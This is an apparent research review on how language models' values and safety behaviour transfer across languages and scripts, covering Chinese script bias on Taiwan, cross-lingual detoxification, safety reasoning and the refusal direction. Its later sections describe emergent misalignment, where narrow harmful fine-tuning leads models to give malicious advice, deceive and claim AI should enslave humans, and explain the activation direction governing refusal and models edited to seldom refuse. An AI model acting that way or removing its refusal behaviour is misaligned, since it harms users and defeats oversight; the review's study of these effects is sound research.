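Chinese has two written forms, so researchers can test whether a model's answers on disputed subjects change with the script as well as with the language. Mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia use Simplified characters, many of which have fewer strokes than the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. Software can convert most text between the two forms character by character.

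Simplified and Traditional Chinese share many characters. 奶茶 (milk tea) is the same in both, and only the second character of 商標 (brand) changes in the Simplified form, 商标. The two versions of a Chinese sentence therefore share many tokens, unlike the Cyrillic and Latin versions of a Serbian sentence. Serbian is still the cleaner control, because each form of Chinese also has its own regional vocabulary, institutions and sources of text. A computer mouse is 鼠标 on the mainland and 滑鼠 in Taiwan. Censors restrict what mainland newspapers and websites publish in Simplified characters, while Taiwan's press and government publish in Traditional ones.

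Script could change a model's answer by acting as a cue to who wrote a text. Different people write in the two forms, so a model that learns to predict text also learns which opinions tend to go with which characters. Script could also matter because it changes the tokens. 陈 and 陳 are the same surname, Chen, but they enter the model as different tokens, and one may be far more common in the training data. A cue to the source should matter mostly where mainland and Taiwanese writers disagree, whereas an effect of the tokens could appear on any subject.

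### Mainland words in Traditional characters

Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, used a benchmark called SC-TC-Bench to test 11 models in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1, three small models trained mainly on Simplified Chinese (Qwen-1.5, ChatGLM-2 and Baichuan-2) and two small models for Traditional Chinese (Breeze and Taiwan-LLM). The tests ran between October 2024 and May 2025, when several of the models were already old, so the exact rates probably don't hold for current models.

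In one task, researchers gave a model the definition of an everyday thing and asked for the word. They chose 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, and asked about each one 15 times per script. An answer was correct if it was the usual word in the region that the script suggested, and "misaligned" if it was the other region's word, even if it was written in the right characters. For example, a model asked in Traditional characters for a spiky yellow tropical fruit should answer *fengli*, the Taiwanese word for pineapple, not the mainland *boluo*.

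Ten of the 11 models gave more correct answers in Simplified Chinese, and Breeze did about equally well in both scripts. All 11 gave misaligned answers, which use the other region's word, more often in Traditional Chinese. On average, a model asked in Traditional characters used the mainland word at least three times out of 15 for 37.5 of the terms, while a model asked in Simplified characters used the Taiwanese word that often for only 4.4. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 recognised the thing about equally often in both scripts, so their results differed because of the words they chose for it.

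The likely cause is a shortage of Taiwanese text. Developers don't publish their training data, so Lyu and colleagues counted the terms in nine public text collections instead. Even in the Traditional Chinese collections, the ratio of mainland to Taiwanese words was much higher for the terms that models tended to misalign than for the rest.

This is transfer between scripts, though not a useful kind. The model connects a definition in Traditional characters with a word it learned mostly from Simplified text. A model that relied strongly on script to infer region would have switched words, so script must be a weak cue here, at least for less common words. Models can also use the wrong script. In *VisTW*, Tam, Shih and colleagues measure how often models that process images as well as text write Simplified characters in reply to prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin.

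### Choosing an employee by name

The other task was a crude imitation of hiring. The model received a list of 20 names and was asked to pick the employee whose name suggested the best qualifications. Ten were common mainland names in Simplified characters, and ten were common Taiwanese names in Traditional characters. A careful model would decline to choose, and one that chose without a regional preference would pick mainland names half the time. The instruction came in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese or English, with 18,000 prompts for each.

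Most models chose Taiwanese names more often, the opposite of their preference for mainland words. The exceptions were ChatGLM-2, which favoured mainland names in all three languages, and Taiwan-LLM, which favoured them when the instruction was in English or Simplified Chinese. Few models consistently declined to choose a name. With instructions in Simplified Chinese, GPT-4o picked a name from the list 98% of the time, while Breeze failed to give a valid name 81% of the time, typically responding that it had too little information.

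Lyu and colleagues then tried to explain the preference and found that a name's popularity made little difference. The pattern hardly changed when they matched names by how common each was in its own region, and most models' choices had no significant relationship with how often a name appears in a large web archive.

Gender explained part of the preference for Taiwanese names. Only 18 of the 152 mainland names were men's names, compared with 100 of the 200 Taiwanese ones, and most models preferred men. When every list had five men and five women from each region, the preference shrank but did not disappear. Only four of the 11 models then favoured mainland names when the instruction was in Simplified Chinese.

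The researchers did not control for the age that a name suggests. Their mainland names include 建国 ("build the nation"), which was fashionable in the decades after the People's Republic was founded in 1949. A preference for younger-sounding names could therefore look like a preference for Taiwanese names.

Some models also seem to favor particular characters. 俊, which can mean "talented" or "handsome", makes up 4.75% of the characters in the Taiwanese given names but does not occur in the mainland ones. Baichuan-2 and Qwen-1.5 often explained their choices without being asked, using words like "talented" and "wisdom" more for Taiwanese names.

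To test this more directly, Lyu and colleagues compared pairs of names with the same given name but different surnames. They measured how likely a model was to write each surname when the prompt didn't mention a job, and again in the hiring task. Across seven open models, the same surname was more likely in both measurements in 58% to 98% of pairs. Five of the seven also gave Taiwanese surnames significantly higher probabilities in general. A model may therefore pick someone partly because the name is more probable in general, rather than because of any opinion about Taiwan. However, the paper's main text and appendix describe the pairs differently, which makes the result harder to interpret.

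The script of the instruction also mattered. On lists with two men and eight women from each region, GPT-3.5 chose a mainland name in 86% of its valid answers when the instruction was in Simplified Chinese, but in only 41% when it was in Traditional Chinese. It looks as if the model inferred the employer's location from the script, although GPT-3.5 also gave far fewer valid answers in Traditional Chinese (402, compared with 1,129 in Simplified Chinese), and Llama-3-70B shifted in the opposite direction, from 18% to 38%.

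### The same name in two scripts

All these comparisons involve different names. To isolate the script, Lyu and colleagues made a list of three names, each written once in Simplified and once in Traditional characters. All three were women's names, which removed the effect of gender. They ran 8,000 trials in each of the three instruction languages.

The preference reversed, and most models now chose the Simplified version more than half the time in each instruction language. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Baichuan-2 and Breeze did so in all three languages, and only Qwen-1.5 consistently chose the Traditional version.

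Lyu and colleagues conclude that script partly explains the preference for Taiwanese names, but I think their result suggests that script worked against that preference. If Traditional characters made a name more attractive, models should still have chosen them when the same name was written in both scripts. Instead, most models preferred the Simplified version, so something about the Taiwanese names themselves must have outweighed the effect of script in the original task. Three women's names are too few to be sure of this, and the effect could differ for men's names.

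The researchers also suggest that tokenization contributes, because most of the tokenizers split Traditional names into more pieces. GPT-4o uses an average of 3.06 tokens for mainland names in Simplified characters and 3.54 for the same names in Traditional characters. But the number of tokens doesn't predict which version a model prefers. Breeze uses fewer tokens for Traditional names but preferred the Simplified versions. Qwen-1.5 preferred the Traditional versions, although it uses slightly more tokens for them.

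The tokens could still matter in another way, since a model may have learned different associations for 陈 and 陳. The reversal is the best evidence here that script affects the model through its tokens, because the names and the instruction stayed the same. But the script could also be a cue to the source, since a model might treat a name in Simplified characters as belonging to someone from the mainland.

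### A prediction about Taiwan

Taiwan's status is a better test of whether models use script as a cue, because mainland and Taiwanese sources openly disagree about it. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims Taiwan as a province but has never governed it. Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, has its own elected government.

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in English and Traditional Chinese. An answer failed this Taiwan sovereignty benchmark if it used phrases associated with the PRC's claim to Taiwan, evaded the question or did not acknowledge Taiwan's self-government. The scores therefore measure agreement with one side of a dispute, as well as factual accuracy.

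The paper's summary says that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between languages, but its table of scores shows a difference for only 12. Seven of these did worse in Chinese and five did worse in English. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 each passed eight questions in Chinese and ten in English. DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap, passing five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko found only this difference statistically significant (p = 0.046), but an exact version of the same test gives p = 0.125. Ten questions are too few to establish a difference for any single model.

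Ko did not test Simplified Chinese, but suggested that it might bring even Western models closer to the PRC's position, because they would associate the script with mainland sources. An earlier study, *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), had found a similar pattern. In Simplified Chinese, 6.83% of DeepSeek-R1's 1,200 answers were labelled "propaganda", compared with 2.42% in Traditional Chinese. For OpenAI's o3-mini-high, the figures were 4.83% and 1.58%.

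### Changing only the characters

In October 2026, Ko tested the prediction in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* with 22 pairs of opposing statements. Sixteen pairs were about Taiwan's status and three were about the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests. The other three were controls about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. A program converted the Traditional prompts into Simplified characters without changing the wording, so regional vocabulary could not cause any difference in results between the scripts. The models were NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the United States, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from China.

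The models had to say whether each statement was true. For each pair, Ko calculated

d = P(yes to the statement on Taiwan's side) − P(yes to the statement on the PRC's side)

and averaged the results. A score of +1 means that the model always takes Taiwan's side, −1 that it always takes the PRC's, and 0 that it does not distinguish between them. Subtracting corrects for a general tendency to say yes or no. In Traditional Chinese, for example, Bolt gave "yes" a probability of only 0.06 for "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China". But it also gave "yes" only 0.12 for the statement that Taiwan is *not* part of it, so d was just 0.06.

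The table shows the average scores. A positive score means agreement with the documented record over the official PRC account for the 1989 pairs, and agreement with the true statement for the controls.

| Model and subject | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, Taiwan's status | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, 1989 | +0.34 | +0.20 | +0.43 |
| Bolt, other countries | +0.96 | +0.94 | +0.99 |
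| Qwen, Taiwan's status | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, 1989 | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Qwen, other countries | +0.94 | +0.92 | +0.94 |

In Simplified Chinese, Bolt hardly distinguished between the two sides. It scored almost the same in Traditional Chinese and English, so a comparison of those two, like the one in February, would not have revealed the problem. For the sentence "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China", the probability of "yes" rose from 0.06 in Traditional Chinese to 0.91 in Simplified, though only three of the sentence's 14 characters differ between the scripts. The instructions around the sentence also change.

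Qwen leaned towards the PRC's side in every script, most strongly in Simplified Chinese. Ko also cites a test in which another Chinese model, Kimi K3, passed all ten questions of an earlier version of the benchmark in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified.

These results support the idea that models use script as a cue to a text's source. If Simplified tokens only made the models less accurate, the scores for other countries should have fallen too, but they barely moved. The controls were easy, though. Nobody disputes that Japan is a country, and a small disturbance won't change an answer to which a model assigns a probability close to one. A harder control would be a territorial dispute in which neither Beijing nor Taipei takes a side.

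In Chinese web text, the frequency of political terms about Taiwan differs by script, which is the pattern a model would need to learn. Ko sampled 740,000 Chinese documents from a public collection and searched those that mentioned Taiwan for political terms. Terms typical of the PRC's position appeared in 14.5% of the Simplified documents and 3.9% of the Traditional ones. Terms that treat Taiwan as a state appeared in 4.5% of the Simplified and 11.4% of the Traditional. About twice as many of these documents were in Simplified characters as in Traditional. Most of the documents on Taiwan contained neither kind of term, and the collection is not either model's training data, so the findings make the explanation plausible but don't prove it.

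Wording can also act as a cue. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" in the sentence about belonging to the PRC, Bolt's probability of "yes" in Simplified Chinese fell from 0.91 to 0.23. Ko suggests that the full name may signal a Taiwanese source, as Traditional characters do. Another possibility is that mainland texts constantly repeat the claim about "Taiwan" but rarely about the Republic of China, so the new wording doesn't match a familiar formula. Similar changes to all 16 pairs raised Bolt's score in Simplified Chinese from +0.05 to +0.24, but the gap between the scripts narrowed only from 0.53 to 0.49.

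The gap also remained in versions of both models edited so that they seldom refuse. Adding a direction for script to the activations of one of them hardly changed its answers. Whatever links script to opinion is evidently harder to adjust than the choice of output script, which Gurgurov and colleagues could change with a single direction.

Ko can't tell whether the gap arose in pretraining or post-training. NVIDIA says it tested Bolt for unwanted bias only in English, so its tests could not have detected the gap. When asked in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan's independence, Bolt replied in four of six attempts only that it was a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers. This reply probably comes from post-training. Bolt wrote it in Simplified characters even when the question was in Traditional ones, and never gave the equivalent reply in English, so a trained response can apparently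 transfer between scripts without transferring to another language.

The evidence comes from two heavily compressed models, with reasoning switched off, answering yes or no about one dispute, so it offers little information about the values that models express in everyday conversations. The method still improves on the February benchmark, which relied partly on keywords. When Ko applied similar keyword rules to Bolt's longer answers, 89 failed, but 64 of those did not assert the PRC's position. Many of the 64 only reported it as Beijing's view or denied it.

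A further test could vary characters and vocabulary separately, using mainland and Taiwanese wording in both scripts while keeping a question's political terms the same. If models use script as a cue to where a text comes from, Taiwanese wording should partly offset the effect of Simplified characters. If the characters matter only as tokens, changing unrelated words, such as the one for a computer mouse, should make no difference.

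## Fine-tuning in English and testing in other languages

Unlike tests of finished models, such as Ko's, fine-tuning experiments can show which part of the training produced a difference between languages, because the researchers choose the training examples. They measure a model's behaviour in several languages, train it further on English examples only, and measure again. Any change in the other languages must come from the English training, though it may be a side effect rather than the behaviour the researchers meant to teach.

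### Less toxic text from English examples

By 2024, several studies had found that English training in refusing dangerous requests carried over poorly to other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that English training worked much better against toxicity, meaning insults, threats and other abusive language. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no second model to score the answers. For a prompt x with a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, training minimises

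L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls when the preferred continuation becomes more probable than it was, or the rejected one less probable.

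Li and colleagues trained six models this way on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages, and generated 25 short continuations for each prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one continuation as toxic, averaged over the languages.

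| Model | Before training | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23 (8 billion) | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The two smallest models improved most, probably because training changed all their parameters. In the larger models, the researchers trained only small added matrices, totaling less than 2% of the parameters. All six models wrote somewhat less fluently afterwards.

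To find out why English examples worked in Russian or Korean, Li and colleagues looked at individual neurons in mGPT. Each neuron has an input vector k and an output vector v. If x is the model's current vector, a group of neurons adds the correction

Σ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = g(kᵢ · x),

where g lets positive numbers through and suppresses most negative ones. A neuron therefore becomes active when x points in roughly the same direction as k, and it pushes the model towards the words that v favours.

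The researchers trained a classifier on English comments to find a direction that separates toxic text from the rest, and picked the 100 neurons whose output vectors lay closest to it. Of these, 36 were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Some of them raise the probability of related words in several languages and scripts. One does this for *propaganda*, *corrupt* and *fraud*, and for the first letters of the Russian *пропаганда*.

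Toxic prompts in many of the other languages activated the same neurons, and the neurons' activity fell in every language after the English training. Lowering the activity of these 36 neurons without any training reduced average toxicity over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1. mGPT has 196,608 such neurons, so a tiny part of the network influences toxicity in languages with no alphabet in common. This is stronger evidence of a mechanism shared between languages than similar representations alone, though it comes from one small model.

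The benefit still varied between languages. Li and colleagues used 200 toxic prompts and their translations to test how often they could find the English version of a sentence by picking the most similar vector. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in mGPT's toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French, German, Dutch and Swedish had the most accurate matches and the largest reductions. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. Czech uses the Latin alphabet, so script can't be the whole explanation. These four languages also had the least text in mGPT's training data.

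### Side effects in other languages

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, extended the test to stereotypes and checked what else the training changed. They started with seven models and excluded three that often replied in the wrong language. Llama 3, for example, continued non-English sentences entirely in their original language only 15% of the time. The remaining four were Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also trained the base models of Gemma and Llama, which had not been through post-training.

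They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning. For supervised fine-tuning against bias, they used 95,000 sentences from Panda, a collection in which people changed the gender, race or age of those mentioned, for example from "women like shopping" to "men like shopping". For supervised fine-tuning against toxicity, they used 95,000 harmless comments from news websites. The DPO sets had about 1,100 examples for bias and 25,000 for toxicity. The toxicity examples came from the same source that Li and colleagues used.

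Two of the bias benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, pair a sentence containing a stereotype with one that contradicts it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 is ideal. A third, MBBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about people, many of which can't be answered from the text, and measures how often the model answers with a stereotype. For toxicity, the researchers used prompts in the same 17 languages as the earlier study. They took the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt and averaged these scores.

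Before any fine-tuning, the models were more biased and more toxic in English than in other languages. Aya 23 had a toxicity score of 0.74 in English and averaged 0.54 in the other languages. The benchmarks mostly contain translated American stereotypes, so models may learn these biases largely from English text and only partly transfer them to other languages.

Supervised training on Panda reduced bias on all three benchmarks in nearly every case, while DPO on a small dataset reduced it only for the two Aya models. For toxicity, DPO worked better. It lowered the average score outside English from 0.54 to 0.32 for Aya 23, from 0.47 to 0.28 for Aya Expanse and from 0.54 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, with a much smaller change for Gemma. Supervised training on harmless comments made all four models more toxic, likely because it includes no examples of what to avoid. It may also weaken the safety training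 that these models already had.

The fine-tuning also made the models worse in other ways. After training on Panda, they answered fewer exam questions correctly, used a narrower vocabulary and replied in the wrong language more often. DPO against toxicity made the Aya models less fluent and Llama 3.1 less likely to stay in the language of the prompt. After this training, Llama 3.1 continued one German prompt without abuse, but no longer in German. Such switches can't explain the lower toxicity scores, because the researchers counted only continuations in the right language, and counting all continuations gave almost the same result.

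Some of the reduction in bias could still come from damage to the model rather than from learning. A model that chose between the sentences at random would get a perfect score of 50 on CrowS-Pairs. On MBBQ, bias fell more in Dutch and Turkish than in English, the training language, and in the other languages it also fell for kinds of stereotype that Panda doesn't cover. A loss of ability is more likely to produce this pattern than the transfer of a specific lesson. But bias also fell in the base models, whose fluency and vocabulary hardly suffered, and Neplenbroek and colleagues scored MBBQ only on questions that a model could answer when ordinary first names replaced the social groups. Damage therefore probably explains only some of the effect.

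After DPO, the models often avoided toxicity by treating an abusive prompt as a quotation in a news report, and one model continued an insult as if it were a message from a Canadian family. The original models already did this in their least toxic answers. The training may therefore have partly transferred a habit of style, which is a weaker sort of value than a general tendency not to insult people.

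### What predicted the size of the transfer

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tested six possible explanations for the differences between languages. The first was token overlap with English, measured as the Jaccard similarity between the sets of tokens a model's tokenizer uses for the same sentences in the two languages. The second was the similarity between the model's vectors for English sentences and their translations, averaged over the layers. The next three were closeness to English in language family, geography and grammar. The last was the language's share of CommonCrawl, as a stand-in for the amount of training data.

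For each of six models, they correlated each of the six predictors with the change in toxicity and with the change in bias on CrowS-Pairs, which gives 72 correlations. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that toxicity or bias fell more in languages with more overlap, similarity or data. The table gives the results for three of the predictors.

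| Model | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: sentence similarity | Toxicity: data | Bias: overlap | Bias: sentence similarity | Bias: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | −0.35 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.43 | −0.40 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.32 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.64 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.17 |
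| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.59 | −0.67 | −0.60 | −0.69 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.44 | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.55 |

Neplenbroek and colleagues found that only about ten of the 72 relationships were statistically significant (p < 0.01). No measure of language family, geography or grammar was significant. Token overlap was significant for bias in just one model, and for toxicity only in Gemma. The earlier finding about sentence similarity also held for toxicity only in Gemma, and the relationship was reversed in Aya Expanse. The amount of data was significant for toxicity in all the models except the two Aya models, so the researchers conclude that it predicts transfer best.

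Even this conclusion is weakly supported. The toxicity benchmark covers 16 languages besides English, and with one value per language a correlation must be stronger than about 0.62 to be significant at that level. Only one toxicity correlation is strong enough, the −0.67 for sentence similarity in the base version of Gemma. CrowS-Pairs covers eight languages besides English, which raises the threshold above 0.8, and none of its correlations reach it. One significant result in 72 is about what chance would produce. Neplenbroek and colleagues write that the significant correlations with data lie between −0.6 and −0.4, but their table gives −0.30 for one of the models concerned. Either the table contains an error or the calculation used several measurements per language, which makes significance easier to reach without adding any languages.

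Studies of so few languages can rule out only a very strong correlation between token overlap and transfer. If the true correlation were 0.9, a study of 16 languages would almost always detect it. If it were 0.5, the same study would detect it about a quarter of the time, and a study of eight languages less than a tenth of the time. The results therefore count against the idea that token overlap with English largely determines how much such training transfers to other languages, but they are compatible with a moderate effect.

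The measure of overlap is also crude, because it gives a token that occurs once the same weight as one that occurs a thousand times, and it ignores meaning, which mattered greatly in the Arabic and Chinese models of Kallini and colleagues. They also found that shared tokens matter while a model is first learning two languages. Every model in the later study had already finished that stage, so shared tokens could have helped build its common representations even if token overlap didn't predict the effects of fine-tuning.

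Individual languages are more informative than the correlations. Dutch is as closely related to English as any language in the test and uses the same alphabet. It was among those that benefited most in mGPT, but Neplenbroek and colleagues found little reduction in toxicity in their models. English training also reduced toxicity in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, so transfer doesn't require a common script.

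Toxicity classifiers don't exist for most low-resource languages, so neither study included major African languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined how four models represent harmful prompts in Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili. A simple classifier trained on activations could separate harmful from harmless prompts in English very accurately. But prompts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic mostly formed their own clusters, outside the region occupied by harmful English prompts. Hausa and Twi use Latin letters and Amharic has its own script, so script made little visible difference. Swahili prompts came closest to the English ones, but only in Llama.

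*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) compared models' political opinions before and after alignment and concluded that languages inside a model are interdependent, so developers can't treat alignment data for one language in isolation. The researchers suggest that English may act as the model's "first language" and dominate the others, or that transfer may be so strong that training in any language would affect all of them equally. Training the same opinions in a language other than English would distinguish between these explanations. Earlier work that they discuss found cultural differences after alignment across twelve languages, including non-Western ones, so the result might not extend beyond closely related cultures.

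### Harmful training in English

If good behaviour can spread from English, bad behaviour might too. The clearest test of this uses emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks...* when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and claimed that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

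*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) offers an explanation. A model can learn to misbehave only on the task in the training data, but the general solution, misbehaving everywhere, is more stable and efficient. Such a general disposition is unlikely to depend on the words of one language. If training strengthens a representation that languages already share, the misbehaviour should appear in all of them.

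*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested this on Tiny Aya, a family of 3.35-billion-parameter models that Cohere built to cover 70 languages (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, *Tiny Aya*, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful English datasets and found misalignment in all eight languages they tested: English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. They also found signs of a single direction in the network associated with misalignment, and the effect was strongest in languages whose representations overlapped most with that direction.

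The misalignment thus spread to languages written in Devanagari (Hindi and Marathi) and the Arabic script (Urdu), as well as those written in the Latin alphabet. It is less clear whether it spread equally across scripts. The abstract describes the transfer as non-uniform but gives no rates by language or script, and Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) adds only that its strength varied significantly between language pairs. If rates by language were available, a gap between Hindi and Urdu, which are closely related but use different scripts, would suggest that script affects the transfer. Hausa and Yoruba share an alphabet with English but have little digital text. If they became less misaligned than Hindi, the amount of training data would look more important than the alphabet.

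Researchers usually find a misalignment direction by taking the difference between the average activations for misaligned and aligned answers, the same method Gurgurov and colleagues used to find their direction for script. The result includes every systematic difference between the two sets of answers. If the misaligned answers are also shorter or ruder, the direction will partly represent length or rudeness, and a language could overlap with it for reasons unrelated to values.

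The title of the Tiny Aya study refers to "shared multilingual circuits", which is a stronger claim than a shared direction. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour, and different components can write the same direction into a model's activations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for shared components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful material, such as bad medical advice. Three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were in the same positions in all three versions. This suggests that different kinds of harmful training produce misalignment partly through the same components, but we can't tell from it whether the same heads produce misaligned answers in Portuguese and in Yoruba.

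The link between overlap and transfer in Tiny Aya is also uncertain because it rests on only seven languages other than English, and those with more training data probably have both better representations and more overlap. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* reports that, in one version of the model, a sparse autoencoder found about 218 active features per token in Yoruba but only 103 in Hindi and 101 in Marathi, and that differences in tokenization explained little of this gap. Any comparison of how much languages overlap with a direction would have to account for such differences. To test whether the direction carries misalignment between languages, researchers could estimate it from English answers alone, remove it, and see whether the Hindi and Yoruba answers return to normal.

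### Translating the reasoning as well as the question

Safety training can teach reasoning models how to think about a dangerous request as well as how to reply. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of about 1,000 English examples for this purpose, with reasoning that refers to explicit safety policies. Training on them improved safety by an average of 40% over four benchmarks and reduced reasoning ability by about 1%.

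Al Sahili asked whether the English reasoning would work for other languages in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (2026). The model was a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that another developer had trained to reason in the language of the question. Al Sahili fine-tuned it in three ways: on the original English examples, on examples with translated requests but English reasoning, and on examples with both translated. The table gives the share of safe answers to two sets of harmful requests, averaged over English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai.

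| Training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 0.570 |
| English only | 0.660 | 0.754 |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 0.826 | 0.842 |

English examples alone produced about two thirds of the total improvement on each benchmark, averaged across five languages. The average includes English, so it overstates the improvement in the other four. Translating the requests added most of the rest. Translating the reasoning, which Al Sahili emphasises, added only 0.021 on one benchmark and 0.010 on the other. Differences this small could easily be noise in a single experiment with an automatic judge.

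The model trained on translated requests and reasoning often did better than the English-only model, even in English. Al Sahili suggests that seeing the same safety logic in several languages stops the model from tying it to particular English phrases. This would fit the idea that training works best when it changes representations that languages share. Alternatively, translation may simply have given the model more examples to learn from. Training on an equal number of English paraphrases would test this.

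Hindi did not always follow the general pattern, particularly on JBB. Al Sahili lists translation errors, formatting problems and the way the model handles Hindi reasoning as possible causes. Thai also has a non-Latin script, but two such languages are too few to tell whether script played any part.

### What closer representations can erase

If shared representations carry safety training between languages, developers could try to make the model represent different languages more similarly. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that rewards the model when its vectors for translations of the same prompt point in the same direction. The method needs translated prompts but no model answers in the low-resource languages. The researchers report better safety in several languages with little effect on general usefulness.

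Tests of general usefulness may miss the harm done by cross-lingual alignment. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) point out that some questions should have different answers in different languages. The proportion of water in the human body is the same everywhere, but a person who asks for the emergency number in Korean probably doesn't want the American 911. They tested whether methods that improve answers to the first kind of question harm answers to the second.

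They applied four methods to a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic:

- Instruction tuning on translations of 6,000 English questions and answers.
- The same tuning, alternating with a loss that pulls the middle-layer vectors of translated sentences together and pushes those of unrelated sentences apart.
- A variant of DPO that prefers an answer in the language of the question to the same answer in another language.
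- Steering towards English, which involves no training. The researchers averaged the difference between the vectors for English questions and their translations, and added twice this average at layer 20 while the model worked.

They tested universal knowledge with Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in many languages, and local knowledge with BLEnD, which asks about everyday life in particular places. They deleted phrases such as "in Greece" from the BLEnD questions so that the model had to infer the place from the language.

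All four methods raised the average exam score and lowered the score for local knowledge. Pulling the middle layers together raised exam scores the most, by 2.3 percentage points. The DPO variant gained 1.9 points on the exams but lost 3.4 on local questions, the largest loss of any method. Plain instruction tuning gained 0.9 points and had the smallest local loss, while steering gained only 0.3. The local losses can't be mainly due to the models learning English-speaking customs from the English training conversations, because plain instruction tuning used the same conversations and steering lowered the local score without any training.

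Han and colleagues found that the middle layers of the aligned models merged the representations of exam questions in different languages. Steering improved universal knowledge most in these layers and local knowledge most in deeper ones. They therefore steered the model towards the shared space in the middle layers and towards the local culture in the deeper ones. This recovered some of the local knowledge for every method and kept the gains in transfer, but it did not remove the trade-off.

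Whether losing a local answer is a mistake depends on who is asking. Han and colleagues took Spain as the correct setting for questions in Spanish, although most Spanish speakers live in Latin America. A model that infers a person's country from their language will often be wrong, and the Taiwan results show how the same kind of inference can change a political answer. Developers presumably want some values, such as refusing to help with violence, to be the same everywhere, but manners, forms of address and local law vary from place to place. A method that pulls whole languages together cannot distinguish these cases.

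English preference tuning shows a similar weakness in Urdu. *Pak3H* (2026) compared English test questions with versions adapted to Pakistani norms, laws and institutions. Direct translation changed the results only slightly, but adaptation greatly reduced how often judges preferred the tuned model's answers. GPT-4o mini's score on a combined measure of honesty fell from 70.2% in English to 50.6% in adapted Urdu. Part of this drop must reflect facts about Pakistan that the model never learned in any language, which better transfer from English wouldn't supply.

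## The refusal direction across languages

Training a model in English reduces toxicity in other languages more reliably than it teaches the model to refuse requests in them. Yet researchers understand the mechanism of refusal better than that of any other disposition. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations largely determines whether it refuses a request in English. Others have since looked for this direction in more than 25 languages to learn why models that refuse in English often comply in Yoruba or Tajik.

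### A difference of averages

Researchers calculate the refusal direction from a difference of averages, like the directions for script and misalignment. They run harmful and harmless requests through a model and record the vector at one of the last tokens before the answer begins. At layer j, the direction is

r_j = m_j(harmful) − m_j(harmless),

where m_j is the average vector for each set. Because the subtraction also picks up any other difference between the two sets, researchers check the result by adding a multiple of r_j to the activations and measuring whether the model refuses more often.

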